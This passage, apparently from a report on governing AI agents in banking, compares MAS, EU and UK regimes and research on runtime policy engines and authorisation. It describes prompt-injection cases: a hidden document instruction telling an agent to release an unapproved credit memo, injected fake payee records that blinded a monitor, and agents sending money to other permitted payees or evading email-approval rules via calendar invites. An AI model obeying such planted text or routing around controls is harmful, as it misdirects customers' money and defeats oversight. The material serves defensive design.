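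In Singapore, MAS imposes legal requirements through instruments such as notices. Breaking a guideline is not an offence, but MAS may consider a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm's risk. A bank therefore has good reason to follow the guidelines, even though a customer who lost money could not claim that a breach of them was in itself a breach of the law.

In March 2026, MAS and a consortium of 24 firms and partners completed the MindForge toolkit, voluntary material that helps firms manage the risks of AI, including agents. The Business Times' *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* describes a 26-page handbook for executives, a 173-page operational handbook and a 23-page set of case studies. One case study comes from DBS, a Singaporean bank, which tracks all its AI models in a central repository and introduced an AI coding assistant in phases, with human oversight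 and strict data controls. The case study is a useful account of how a large bank organises itself, but a coding assistant poses different problems from an agent that moves money.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) also wrote a white paper with banks and technology firms, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), published in July 2026. Under SAFR, software checks every action an agent proposes before it takes effect. The software verifies which agent is asking, compares the action with the firm's rules, and then denies it, sends it to a person, allows it, or allows it under observation. It also records each decision in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026).

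SAFR is much closer than the guidelines to a specification engineers could build from, but it has no regulatory force. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not indicate what future guidance will contain. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS, when asked whether SAFR could become mandatory, made no commitment and gave no timetable. This caution is reasonable for a new design, because if MAS made one architecture compulsory now, firms might have to maintain it after a better one was found.

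### The EU regulates uses of AI and the resilience of technology

IBM Promontory's *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) contrasts the "hard law" of the EU's AI Act with US "enforcement and soft law". That description fits some uses of AI in finance, but the Act does little to regulate an agent that pays bills.

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it identifies mainly by purpose. In finance, these include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Making payments is not a listed purpose. The rent agent would therefore not be high-risk, even though it can empty an account, while an agent that scores loan applicants could be high-risk without any power to move money.

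In 2026, EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties for the uses listed above from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. From that date, the supplier of a high-risk system must design it to record events automatically and to let people oversee it, with the ability to intervene or to halt it with a stop button or something similar. The firm using the system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a serious risk to people's health, safety or rights. A bank that builds its own credit agent takes on both sets of duties.

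These requirements are substantial, but they don't control each action a system takes. The Act does not require a person to approve every credit decision, and it sets no time within which the stop function must work. Financial firms can also fulfil the Act's duty to monitor a system by complying with existing financial rules on internal governance. A bank must therefore look to its ordinary supervisor for what is expected on monitoring, one of the most important controls for agents.

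The AI Act's bans on certain manipulative or exploitative uses of AI took effect in February 2025. Since August 2026, suppliers have also had to design systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI, unless it is obvious. A customer should therefore know that the rent agent is a machine, but knowing this will not prevent a wrong payment. EU data protection law also gives people rights against decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect them, such as automatic refusals of credit. Where an exception allows such a decision, the person can usually demand that a human reconsider it. This protects a rejected applicant after the decision, but it doesn't require the lender to have a person review every decision beforehand.

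The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that the AI Act had created uncertainty about agents in finance, and that British banks were ahead of European rivals in trials of customer-facing agents, partly because of the FCA's approach. The uncertainty is understandable, because a general-purpose agent can move from one of the Act's categories to another. If a bank's customer service agent starts assessing whether customers can afford a loan, it may take on a high-risk purpose that nobody planned for. A bank could prevent this by denying the agent access to credit data.

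The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is more relevant to the rent agent. It has applied to EU banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies since 17 January 2025. It covers their information and communications technology in general, so it applies to an agent without needing to mention AI. DORA requires firms to limit access to systems and data to what approved tasks need, to detect unusual activity promptly, and to have plans for containing incidents. They must design network connections that they can cut "instantaneously". The firm's management body bears ultimate responsibility for technology risk, and the firm remains fully responsible even if it uses an outside supplier.

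Several of these duties apply directly to the controls on an agent. The rule on access makes least privilege a legal duty, while the FSB only recommends it. If the rent agent starts sending hundreds of payments to a new account, the firm should detect this and be able to disconnect the agent. But DORA mainly aims to keep systems secure and working. If an agent stays within its permissions but pays the wrong landlord every month, it causes no outage and may not trigger an alarm.

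EU payments law covers part of this remaining problem. When a customer makes an electronic payment remotely, the bank must normally verify the customer's identity with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and tie the approval to the specific amount and payee. If an agent then changed the account number, the approval would no longer be valid. This requirement is a binding approval gate, although it predates concerns about AI agents. It has exceptions, including some small payments and payees the customer has marked as trusted. An agent that could use these exceptions freely would avoid much of the protection.

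### Reporting incidents and near-misses

Supervisors can also learn about faulty agents from firms' own reports. The FCA's Jessica Rusu said in October 2026 that existing rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Rusu called near-miss reporting for agents a "regulatory priority", according to Legal 500. Requiring firms to report near-misses would go further than the main reporting duties elsewhere, most of which apply only after something has gone seriously wrong.

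Under DORA, a firm must report a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, with fuller reports to follow. Whether an incident is major depends on factors such as which services and how many customers it affects, how long it lasts, and how much it costs. One wrong payment of €1,150 would not qualify, but the same fault across thousands of accounts might. US banks must tell their main federal regulator about the most serious computer-security incidents within 36 hours, but an agent misunderstanding a customer may not count as a security incident.

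Singapore's AI guidelines call for clear internal reporting of AI incidents. Its binding notices on technology risk apply beyond AI and limit unscheduled downtime of critical systems within any 12 months. MAS has proposed to make explicit that partial and intermittent disruptions count towards the limit, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed amendments to notices on technology risk management*. If a bank's payments depend on an agent, shutting down the agent when it misbehaves might use up some of the permitted downtime, so staff might hesitate to do it. A fallback that can process payments without the agent would largely solve this problem.

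A near-miss is hard to define for an agent. Suppose a policy engine blocks 200 payments a day because they exceed £1,000 and lack the customer's confirmation. Most are legitimate payments that customers forgot to confirm, and the control is working as intended. If the bank reported every one, the FCA would learn very little. A more useful report would cover a payment to a fraudster that passed every automated check and failed only because an employee happened to recognise the account number, since the next such payment might go through.

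To tell these cases apart, a bank needs to record the actions it blocked as well as those that went through, and the reason for each block. A firm that logs only completed transactions will have no near-misses to report, even if it has had many. If the FCA relied on the number of reports alone, such a firm would look safer than a competitor with better records.

### The regimes compared

The texts that describe runtime controls most precisely tend to be the least binding. SAFR, which specifies a check before every action, is voluntary. The Consumer Duty binds every UK firm that serves retail customers but doesn't mention tool calls. DORA and the high-risk part of the AI Act are partial exceptions because they require some specific technical measures.

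In the table, "not named" means that a regime leaves the firm to decide whether to use the control. The firm may still need it to meet a broader duty.

| Regime | Human approval | Action limits | Logging | Real-time monitoring | Shutdown | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | Agents out of scope | Agents out of scope | Agents out of scope | Agents out of scope | Agents out of scope | No |
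| US: duty to avoid unsafe or unsound practices | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Yes |
| UK: Consumer Duty and Senior Managers Regime | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Yes |
| UK: FCA publications on AI and agents, 2026 | Oversight and escalation triggers | Compliance controls, details left to the firm | Agent inventory encouraged | Controls should manage risk in real time | Fallback options | No new duties |
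| Singapore: MAS guidelines | Human oversight | Controls in proportion to risk, including autonomy | AI inventory | Monitoring, speed left to the firm | Limit, suspend or replace suppliers' AI if risk is too high | No, but MAS expects compliance from October 2027 and October 2028 |
| Singapore: SAFR | Yes, for escalated actions | Yes, checked before each action | Yes | Yes, at each action | Can deny individual actions | No |
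| EU: AI Act, high-risk systems only | People must be able to intervene, but need not approve each action | Use within the supplier's instructions | Yes | Monitoring, speed not set | Yes, a stop function | Yes, from December 2027 for credit and insurance uses |
| EU: DORA | Not named for agents' actions | Access limited to approved tasks | Yes | Prompt detection of unusual activity | Network connections that firms can cut at once | Yes, since January 2025 |

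## Rules on the sequence of an agent's steps

An agent can break a bank's policy through steps that the bank allows individually. Releasing a credit memo is routine, but releasing it before a manager has signed it off is a breach. It is also a breach for the rent-paying agent to pay a landlord whose bank details it has just changed because of an email. A check that examines each tool call without a record of earlier steps can't detect these breaches.

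Agents make this kind of mistake in tests. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for a simulated online shop whose policy required it to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. The agent opened an order and disclosed its details before confirming who was asking. A second language model that was checking the agent's actions against the policy allowed this.

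### A workflow as a set of allowed moves

Szpruch and colleagues propose that banks write down each workflow as a labelled transition system, a standard tool in computer science. It works like the rules of a board game, which define the positions, the moves, and where each move leads. They write it as W = (s₀, S, Π, δ):

- S is the set of states. A state holds the minimum information needed for control decisions, such as the user's role, the sensitivity of the data and whether an approval exists.
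- s₀ is the state at the start of a run.
- Π is the set of actions. Each action uses one capability, and the bank can label it according to whether it reads, computes, writes or sends.
- δ is the transition function. It takes a state and an action and returns the next state. If it has no entry for that pair, the action cannot happen.

A run is then a sequence τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T) of alternating states and actions. For the rent agent, the state could record whether the payee's details have changed during the run and whether the customer has confirmed the change. After an unconfirmed change, δ would have an entry for "ask the customer" but none for "pay".

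At each step, the policy engine also makes governance decisions. Szpruch and colleagues define such a decision as a function f: S × Θ → {0, 1}, which takes the current state and a set of thresholds Θ and returns a yes or a no, such as allow or block. The function uses five measurable attributes of the state:

| Attribute | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0 to 1 | How well the current task agrees with verified knowledge |
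| Verified | 0 or 1 | Whether an independent check has confirmed the current result |
| Length | Whole number | How many steps the run has taken |
| Information | 0 or 1 | Whether new, unverified information has entered the run |
| Confidence | 0 to 1 | How strong the evidence for the current result is |

There are four thresholds: a minimum alignment, a maximum length, a minimum confidence for accepting a result, and a confidence level below which the run goes to a person.

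### The guards and the three endings

The policy engine evaluates the guards in a fixed order of priority:

1. If the run has reached its maximum length, stop.
2. If alignment is below the minimum, retrieve more information.
3. If no independent check has confirmed the current result, run one.
4. If the check is complete but confidence is below the escalation level, escalate to a person.
5. If the result has passed its check and the run is within its maximum length, continue.
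6. If new information has passed its check, store it.
7. If none of these applies, stop or move to a fallback state.

A run can end in three ways. It halts normally when it reaches a verified result, escalates when it has a candidate result but too little confidence in it, and abstains when it uses up its permitted steps without a verified result. Szpruch and colleagues want banks to record escalation and abstention separately, because staff can examine the candidate result from an escalated run but need to investigate an abstention more fully.

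An engineer couldn't code this list as it stands. If the policy engine acts on the first guard that applies, it will never reach guards 6 and 7. Any run that gets past guards 1 and 3 is within its maximum length and has a verified result, so guard 5 always applies. Guard 1 also "halts" a run that has used up its steps, but under the definitions of the endings, this counts as abstaining. And no guard uses the minimum confidence for accepting a result. These faults are easy to fix, but they show that specialists can write seven short rules, some of which never take effect. A bank with hundreds of rules would need software to look for such faults.

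### The credit memo

The framework's main example is a credit memo, the document a lender uses to decide on a loan. Company A has applied for a revolving credit facility, which it could draw on and repay repeatedly. An agent drafts the memo, and a person must approve it before release.

| State | What is true in this state | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | The agent has retrieved nothing | Retrieve |
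| s₁ | The agent has recent accounts from approved sources | Compute |
| s₂ | The financial ratios match an independent calculation | Draft |
| s₃ | The memo cites evidence for every claim, and approval is pending | A person approves |
| s₄ | The system has an authenticated record of the approval | Release |
| s₅ | The memo is out, and the run halts | None |

Szpruch and colleagues imagine that the agent retrieves audited accounts that are 26 months old, when the bank's policy sets a limit of 18. A language model with only a written instruction sometimes misses the breach because more recent dates appear elsewhere in the text. A date comparison outside the model catches it every time, provided the recorded date is right. The system then escalates the run and logs what the agent retrieved.

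At the computation step, a calculator outside the model recomputes the ratios, and a mismatch also escalates the run. The agent can start drafting only if verified evidence supports every claim.

Suppose one of the retrieved documents contains a hidden instruction to release the memo on the grounds that the credit committee has approved it. The model may follow it and request a release, but the run is in s₃, and δ has no entry for releasing from s₃. Only an authenticated approval record can move the run to s₄, so a message in the conversation such as "approval confirmed verbally" doesn't count.

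This is the most convincing part of the framework, although a bank would need to change two details. First, the example uses the same attribute, Verified, for checked ratios and for human approval. If an engineer wrote the release rule as "Verified = 1" and left out the restriction on s₃, the earlier ratio check might be enough to release the memo. Approval should have its own field. Second, the example doesn't tie the approval to a particular version of the memo. The software should release only the exact text the person approved.

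### Capabilities as the unit of validation

Building and testing such a system from scratch for every workflow would be expensive, so Szpruch and colleagues want banks to validate capabilities and reuse the results. The independent risk function keeps a catalogue of approved capabilities. Each entry lists the capability's permitted tools and its constraints, such as required approvals and prohibited sequences, and comes with an "evidence pack" of known failures, tests, thresholds and monitoring signals.

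Three workflows illustrate this: summarising documents about a customer's identity, reviewing a model validation report, and drafting a credit memo. All three draw on four capabilities, which are extracting information from long documents, retrieving evidence with its sources, calculating, and drafting or releasing text under policy rules. The bank tests retrieval once, including whether it uses approved sources and recent documents. It can then reuse the test results for each workflow, with stricter thresholds for the credit memo, where an old document could affect a lending decision.

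A new workflow inherits the existing approvals unless it increases the risk. Risk increases if the workflow gives the agent more autonomy or stronger permissions, makes failure more harmful, exposes the agent to more outside input, or makes mistakes harder to reverse. The same five factors determine a workflow's risk tier. A bank that has approved "prepare a payment" for an agent that assists staff could not reuse that approval for an agent that sends payments itself.

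The savings are plausible, but separate evidence about each capability doesn't show that the capabilities are safe together. Szpruch and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities can interact in ways that isolated tests miss, and their programme includes integration tests for each new workflow. The transition rules make those tests more manageable by ruling out most sequences.

The catalogue could also compromise the risk function's independence. If its standards become too prescriptive, the risk function ends up designing the agents it is supposed to challenge. Szpruch and colleagues recognise this danger but leave each bank to manage it.

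### Policies over the whole path

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) takes a more general approach than listing the allowed moves. The firm writes policies that score each step the agent proposes. Policy j is a function πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ) → [0, 1] that gives the probability that the step would violate the policy. Here A is the agent's identity, Pᵢ is its path so far, s* is the proposed step, and Σ is information shared across the firm's agents.

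One example policy returns a score of 1 if a high-risk agent proposes an external action and its path contains no human approval. Another applies when an agent proposes to send data outside the firm, and divides the highest sensitivity level of the data the agent has touched by the maximum on the firm's scale. If the most sensitive file the agent has read is at level 3 out of 5, the score is 0.6. The policy engine combines the scores into v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, the probability that the step violates at least one policy. Depending on v, the engine allows the step, pauses the run for guidance or approval, or blocks the step.

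Ordinary access control is a special case of this framework in which the decision depends only on the agent and the type of action, not on the agent's earlier steps. Written instructions to the model fall outside the framework because they don't evaluate anything. Neither can enforce a rule that depends on earlier steps, so such a rule has to be evaluated while the agent is running.

The arithmetic is less convincing. If 20 policies each give a step a 5% chance of a violation, v is about 64%, and the engine may block a step that no single policy would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues warn about this kind of interaction. In addition, the formula gives a true probability only if violations of different policies are independent, but two policies about customer data will often be violated together.

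They also suggest that a firm limit the expected number of violations across all its agents, using the score at the last step of each run. This could miss serious violations. Under their example policy, any step that sends nothing outside the firm scores 0 for data leakage. An agent that emailed a confidential file and then saved a harmless note would end its run with a score of 0. Using the highest score in the run would be safer.

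In practice, Kaptein and colleagues expect the policy engine to keep a short summary of the path instead of rereading all of it. The summary might contain the highest data sensitivity so far, the number of steps, and whether a person has approved anything. This is close to what Szpruch and colleagues call a state. The more important difference is that the transition system blocks any move that nobody listed, while path policies allow any step that no policy forbids. The transition system is safer for a short, predictable workflow such as the credit memo, and for most workflows that move money. It would suit an open-ended research agent badly, because the agent's designers can't list every useful move in advance.

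### Permissions, prohibitions and duties

Some rules require a step after an action. A guard can hold a payment until it is approved, but it can't ensure that someone files a report the following week. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with deontic logic, the logic of permission, prohibition and obligation. The paper's prototype, AgenticRei, also has dispensations, which waive an obligation, and priorities, which settle conflicts between rules.

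In one of their examples, a payments agent may not make a high-value payment on its own. A credential from the firm's treasury authority overrides this prohibition, and the payment then creates an obligation to file a currency transaction report with the US authorities within 15 days. A dispensation waives the report for exempt customers. Anything the policy doesn't expressly permit is refused. Because the limit on the agent's autonomy is part of the policy, raising it requires a recorded policy change, not just a new setting.

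AgenticRei enforces the prohibition but not the obligation. It notifies the agent about the report, records a deadline, and alerts someone if the deadline passes. A bank would do better to have ordinary software file the report, since it can't skip or misread the instruction. If a duty falls due during the run, the bank can also turn it into a rule about order, for example by preventing the run from finishing until the report is filed.

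The example also shows how easily a formal rule can depart from the law it represents. US law requires currency transaction reports for cash transactions above $10,000, and electronic payments are not cash transactions. As printed, the policy requires the report for every payment with treasury approval, whatever its size. It also contains no permission for payments without treasury approval, so the agent could not pay a month's rent unless another policy allowed it. Joshi and colleagues wrote the policy as an illustration, and a bank would presumably correct it before use, but a policy engine would enforce any uncorrected mistakes every time.

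### Turning written policy into rules

Someone has to translate a bank's written policies into rules that software can evaluate. Szpruch and colleagues assign this work to the business and the risk function but offer no method for checking the translation. Kaptein and colleagues suggest templates that compliance staff could fill in, such as "this type of action requires approval for this class of agent". Joshi and colleagues regard writing policies at scale as an open problem.

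Language models can produce a first draft of these rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested this on the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop. Structural defects appeared in 37% of the rules that a language model extracted for the airline and 13% of those for the shop. For example, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that performed the login. Another draft rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could check a flight's status. A more capable model also made structural errors.

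NOMOS finds such defects without a language model. It compares each rule with the list of tools and the inputs they accept, then repairs or rejects faulty rules. The researchers also replayed the rules on recorded runs to see whether they would have blocked legitimate work. During development, this exposed a rule that would have blocked 95.9% of the calls to one tool in successful runs.

With the corrected rules in place, the share of record-changing tool calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. These figures cover only the policy clauses that the researchers had encoded for scoring. The airline's starting figure is 36.8% if the clause about customer confirmation is read as letting one confirmation cover several changes. A bank's compliance staff would have to settle such ambiguities before anyone could write the rule.

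Checking a rule's structure can't show that the rule has the right meaning. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) describes a tool that turned written access policies into code, and 95.3% of its output compiled. Compiling shows that a computer can read the code, but not that the code matches the policy. *interwhen* (2026) goes further by having a language model write the checking program and a mathematical proof that it meets a formal specification. A person still has to confirm that the specification matches the written policy.

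*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) describes a system that allows an agent's action only if the theorem prover Lean 4 can prove that it satisfies the encoded financial rules. The project covers a US Securities and Exchange Commission rule on brokers' access to markets and an industry rule on supervising staff. The market access rule is partly suited to this method because it requires financial limits on orders, and software can compare an order with a limit. The supervision rule requires a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance, which nobody can prove from a tool call.

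In one experiment, Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the simulated shop's policy document into rules, and these worked as well as rules written by a person. With either set, a small agent followed the encoded rules in every task and completed 42% of tasks. This is encouraging, but a shop's returns policy is much simpler than a bank's rules on lending or money laundering.

A bank can still test a translation before relying on it. The policy's owners can write cases that the rules should allow and cases that the rules should block. The bank can then run the rules in a mode that only flags violations, as Kaptein and colleagues recommend, and investigate unexpected results. Replaying old runs is also useful. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a deterministic checker made the same decision on all 2,975 tool calls whether it ran in a simulated live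 mode or afterwards. But a replay can't show what the agent would have tried next if the checker had blocked a call.

### When the inputs to a rule are wrong

Even a correct rule can give unreliable results if its inputs are unreliable, and Szpruch and colleagues don't explain how to calculate alignment or confidence. They reject basing binding decisions on the two obvious methods, measuring how similar two texts are and asking another language model. A bank could deterministically count how many claims in a memo have citations, but deciding whether each citation supports its claim usually takes judgement.

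Small errors in that judgement would add up. In the credit memo example, drafting requires an alignment of exactly 1, so every claim must pass. Suppose a memo makes 60 sound claims and a model-based checker wrongly rejects 1% of such claims, independently of one another. The system would block about 45% of such memos. Lowering the threshold would let more of them through, but also some unsupported claims.

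An attacker may also be able to influence the inputs. Szpruch and colleagues argue that a hidden instruction can't alter the transitions because it doesn't affect the state's attributes. This is true of the approval record, which comes from outside the agent, but doubtful for an alignment score that software calculates partly from documents the attacker has written.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a similar attack on a payments rule in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Their rule flagged transfers to any payee not already in the account's records. They then added one line to each recorded run, formatted to look like a record of the attacker's account. The rule then missed 94% of the 403 suspicious banking runs it had previously flagged. The researchers fixed this by trusting only information returned by the agent's own lookups. After the fix, the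 same attack failed every time, and the rule detected the original attacks as well as before. The fix wouldn't help if an attacker controlled the database itself.

The order of steps also doesn't show whether an approval covers the right action. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a tool that records which earlier messages, results and approvals may have influenced each action. A rule can then require an approval connected to that action instead of accepting any approval from earlier in the run. FORGE can also block an email that depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file. Its guarantee assumes that the policy expresses what the firm wants and that the recorded facts are true.

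Rules about order don't control what happens inside a permitted step. A misleading passage in a company's annual report could persuade the agent to leave a lawsuit out of the credit memo. Every remaining claim could still have a citation, and the person approving the memo might never learn about the lawsuit. In tests on a simulated bank, Yu and colleagues found that their rules stopped every transfer to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attack runs, the agent sent the money to a different payee already in the customer's history, which the policy allowed. To prevent this, the bank has to compare the payee and amount with what the customer asked for.

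### What has been built and measured

Szpruch and colleagues' framework is the most detailed proposal for banks but has the least experimental evidence, since they report no experiments. Senior staff from several banks, including HSBC and US Bank, reviewed drafts of the framework, but this doesn't mean those banks use it. Its companion website, *Model Risk Management for Agentic AI*, is a teaching demonstration.

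| Work | What exists | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Szpruch and colleagues | Worked example and teaching demonstration | Nothing |
| Kaptein and colleagues | Commercial software, still in development | Nothing |
| Joshi and colleagues | Prototype with simulated credentials | Speed of decisions |
| Kamath and colleagues | Working research system | Compliance and completed tasks at a simulated shop and airline |
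| Yu and colleagues | Working research system | The same, plus attacks in four simulated settings, including a bank |
| Kekatos and colleagues | Monitor for recorded runs | Attacks detected and false alarms |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Working research system | Attacks and completed tasks in simulated settings |

The software in the second row comes from Kyvvu, and two of the three authors are affiliated with the company. The software gives policy violations a severity score, but nobody has yet calibrated these scores against actual violation rates, so a firm can't treat a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance of a violation.

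The experiments on working systems support enforcing rules outside the model. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policies in 77.4% of the tasks that Kamath and colleagues set, and GPT-5 in 83.7%. With enforcement, both reached 100%, largely because the system only lets through tool calls that satisfy the encoded rules. The small increase in the share of tasks completed within policy is more informative. That share rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may break fewer rules without enforcement.

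The results for banking show a clearer drawback. In the simulated bank, Yu and colleagues cut the success rate of attacks from 46.5% to zero. When there was no attack, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, although with only 16 tasks this could be chance. One legitimate payment failed because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill, and the rules allowed payments only to payees whom the customer had named or already paid. The rent agent would have the same problem with a new landlord, unless it could ask the customer to confirm the account.

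Kekatos and colleagues found even more false alarms with generic rules, which flagged any risky action without an earlier approval. On recorded runs from the same simulated bank, these rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of legitimate runs, partly because the simulated customer sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything, so every payment looks unapproved. A bank that records real approvals should get fewer false alarms, but these runs can't show how many fewer.

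## Authorising each action an agent takes

A rule about the order of steps can require an approval before a payment, but the bank also has to know who gave the approval, which agent may rely on it, and whether it covers this payee and amount. Authorisation checks these points for each tool call, just before the call takes effect.

### One transfer through the check

Suppose the rent-paying agent is ready to send £1,150 to the landlord. Before the instruction reaches the payments system, the policy engine compares it with the authority the customer has given. An illustrative check might cover six points:

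| Point | In the rent payment | A reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is asking | The bank's rent agent, version 12 | The bank has withdrawn version 12 |
| For whom | The customer logged in to the app | The account belongs to someone else |
| Under what authority | One payment to an existing payee, up to £1,200, within ten minutes | The ten minutes are over |
| With which tool | "Send a domestic payment" | The permission covers only reading balances |
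| To which payee | The landlord's account on the bank's register | The account number changed during the run |
| How much | £1,150 | The instruction is for £11,500 |

The language model supplies only the tool, the payee and the amount. Ordinary software adds the rest, including the customer's identity, from credentials that the model can't edit. If the model could choose which customer it was acting for, anyone who got it to name a different customer could reach that customer's money. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with a lot of authority misuses it on behalf of someone with less.

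The engine then allows the payment, blocks it or escalates it to a person. If it allows the payment, it should issue a permit for that exact payment, which the payments system checks before sending the money. Otherwise the agent could get approval for £1,150 and then send £11,500. If the engine blocks the payment, it should give the agent a reason. An agent told that the payee is not on the register can ask the customer to confirm the account. Without a reason, it may try to make the payment another way.

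### Least privilege and complete mediation

The principles behind this check are much older than AI agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) takes them from a classic list by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who were writing about ordinary programs and files.

The software that connects agents to other systems often gives them more access than their task needs, which goes against the principle of least privilege. It may open a whole mailbox to an agent that needs one email thread, or a customer's full transaction history to an agent that needs to see only last month's rent payment. The policy engine can narrow that access for the length of a run.

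Permissions should also expire quickly, because a thief can use a stolen permission only while it lasts. Tallam's design forbids open-ended permissions. An agent on a long task has to renew its permissions at intervals, which gives the bank a record of each renewal and a chance to refuse it.

Under default denial, the policy engine refuses any action that no permission covers, and no action goes through if the engine is down. This is the right choice for payments, but the bank needs another way for customers to pay when the engine fails.

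Complete mediation means that every route to a side effect passes through the check. This is probably the hardest of these principles to achieve. For example, an agent that can run its own code might contact the payments system directly. The bank can prevent this by keeping payment credentials out of the agent's reach and having the payments system reject any instruction without a permit.

An agent can also produce the same effect with a different tool. In one of Tallam's examples, a firm requires approval for emails to outsiders, but the agent adds an outsider to a meeting, and the calendar sends that person the details. A bank that guards only the "send payment" tool could likewise overlook a new standing order. Tallam proposes attaching the rule to the effect, such as moving a customer's money, so that it covers every tool that has that effect. Someone still has to label the tools correctly,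 because the rule won't apply to a tool with a missing label.

Tallam adds that this stops an agent from splitting a large refund into small credits that each fall below an approval threshold. That is true only if every credit needs approval or the engine keeps a running total.

### The five-plane architecture

Tallam, who works at the AI company Kamiwaza, separates deciding on an action from enforcing the decision. A "reasoning plane" makes every decision. Despite its name, it is a policy engine and not a language model. Four other planes, or layers, enforce the decision using security systems that most large firms already have. For the rent payment, they might work like this:

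- The identity plane issues a short-lived credential for this payment only.
- The network plane lets the agent connect to the payments service.
- The endpoint plane confirms that the agent is running on an approved machine.
- The data plane limits which of the customer's records the agent can read.

Many firms let each of these systems decide separately. All four might then approve the payment because none has data showing that the payee's details changed a minute earlier.

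The design represents authority as a chain. In Tallam's banking example, an agent works for a customer-service representative, who is acting for a customer. Each link has a set of permissions, and the agent's effective authority is whatever appears in all of them:

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

K₀ is the customer's set of permissions and Kₙ is the agent's. The engine first removes expired permissions. The representative may serve thousands of customers, but only the part of that access within this customer's grant enters the chain, so the agent can't use the representative's position to reach another customer's account.

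Tallam also requires each link to pass on no more than it received, or Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ. If every link followed this rule and nothing expired, K* would equal the last set. The intersection is needed partly because permissions do expire. A delegated permission may not last longer than the one it came from, but the design compares their durations rather than their end times. Suppose the customer grants ten minutes at 9:00, and at 9:08 the agent delegates the task to a second agent, also for ten minutes. The second agent's permission would run until 9:18, but the intersection removes it at 9:10, when the customer's permission expires.

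Once it has K*, the engine refuses the action if the necessary permission is missing. It then checks limits on details such as the payee and amount, looks at what has already happened in the run, chooses a response and writes a record. It can allow, deny, pause, escalate or modify the action, defer it until some condition holds, narrow the agent's permissions, or roll back earlier steps. Modifying an action is useful for replacing a raw customer number with a coded reference, but a bank should not let software alter the payee or amount of a payment the customer has already approved.

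The banking agent in the example can read accounts, explain transactions, send transfers and update payees. The engine intercepts each transfer just before it leaves the system and treats it as irreversible, so the policy requires approval first. The engine also blocks the dangerous sequence of reading an account and then changing a payee.

For less serious actions, the design lets some planes report after the action has happened, and rolls the action back if any of them failed to enforce the decision. A bank can't use that option for payments because it may be unable to recover the money, so every relevant plane has to confirm before the payment is made.

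Tallam built and tested the decision-making core but simulated the agent and the other four planes. The software calculated K* correctly in all 5,000 randomly generated chains. It also rejected all 5,000 attempts to delegate a permission that the delegator didn't have. Decisions took 5 to 15 microseconds on average, not counting the other planes. In a test of the records, the software detected 88.2% of 2,000 deletions. It missed deletions at the end of the log until Tallam added a regular signed note of the latest entry, and then it detected every deletion.

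Tallam also replayed some of the paper's attacks, including one in which an agent reads a confidential document and then sends a message outside the firm. The core stopped them, but the replay did not include the bank transfer. These tests show that the code follows its own definitions, but they don't measure how many fraudulent payments the architecture would stop or how many legitimate ones it would block. Tallam says that a test with a live agent has not yet been done.

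A firm that adopts the design is also limited to the checks its agent software allows. Nearly all such software allows a check at the tool call, but little allows a check on the agent's plan. This is tolerable for payments, because the tool call sends the money. A more serious weakness is that an attacker who takes over the reasoning plane controls every decision.

### SAGE-Fin and the difference between information and permission

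A valid chain of delegation shows that the customer was entitled to ask for a payment, but not that the facts behind the payment are still current. *Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called SAGE-Fin. It starts from the premise that an agent can have correct information and still lack permission to act on it.

One example comes from a real customer-service system at a digital-asset platform. A customer asked about a fee, and the system answered from the general fee schedule. The schedule was genuine, but this customer's fee depended on an account tier that the system had not checked. The system had enough information to describe the schedule, but not enough to commit to a fee for this account.

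SAGE-Fin first turns an agent's proposal into a structured request that states the intended effect and the evidence it needs. A live trade, for instance, needs evidence including a fresh price, risk controls and the user's authorisation. The system lists any missing or outdated evidence as "coverage debt", which can limit or block what the agent may do. If the request passes, a trusted component issues a receipt for the exact message or instruction.

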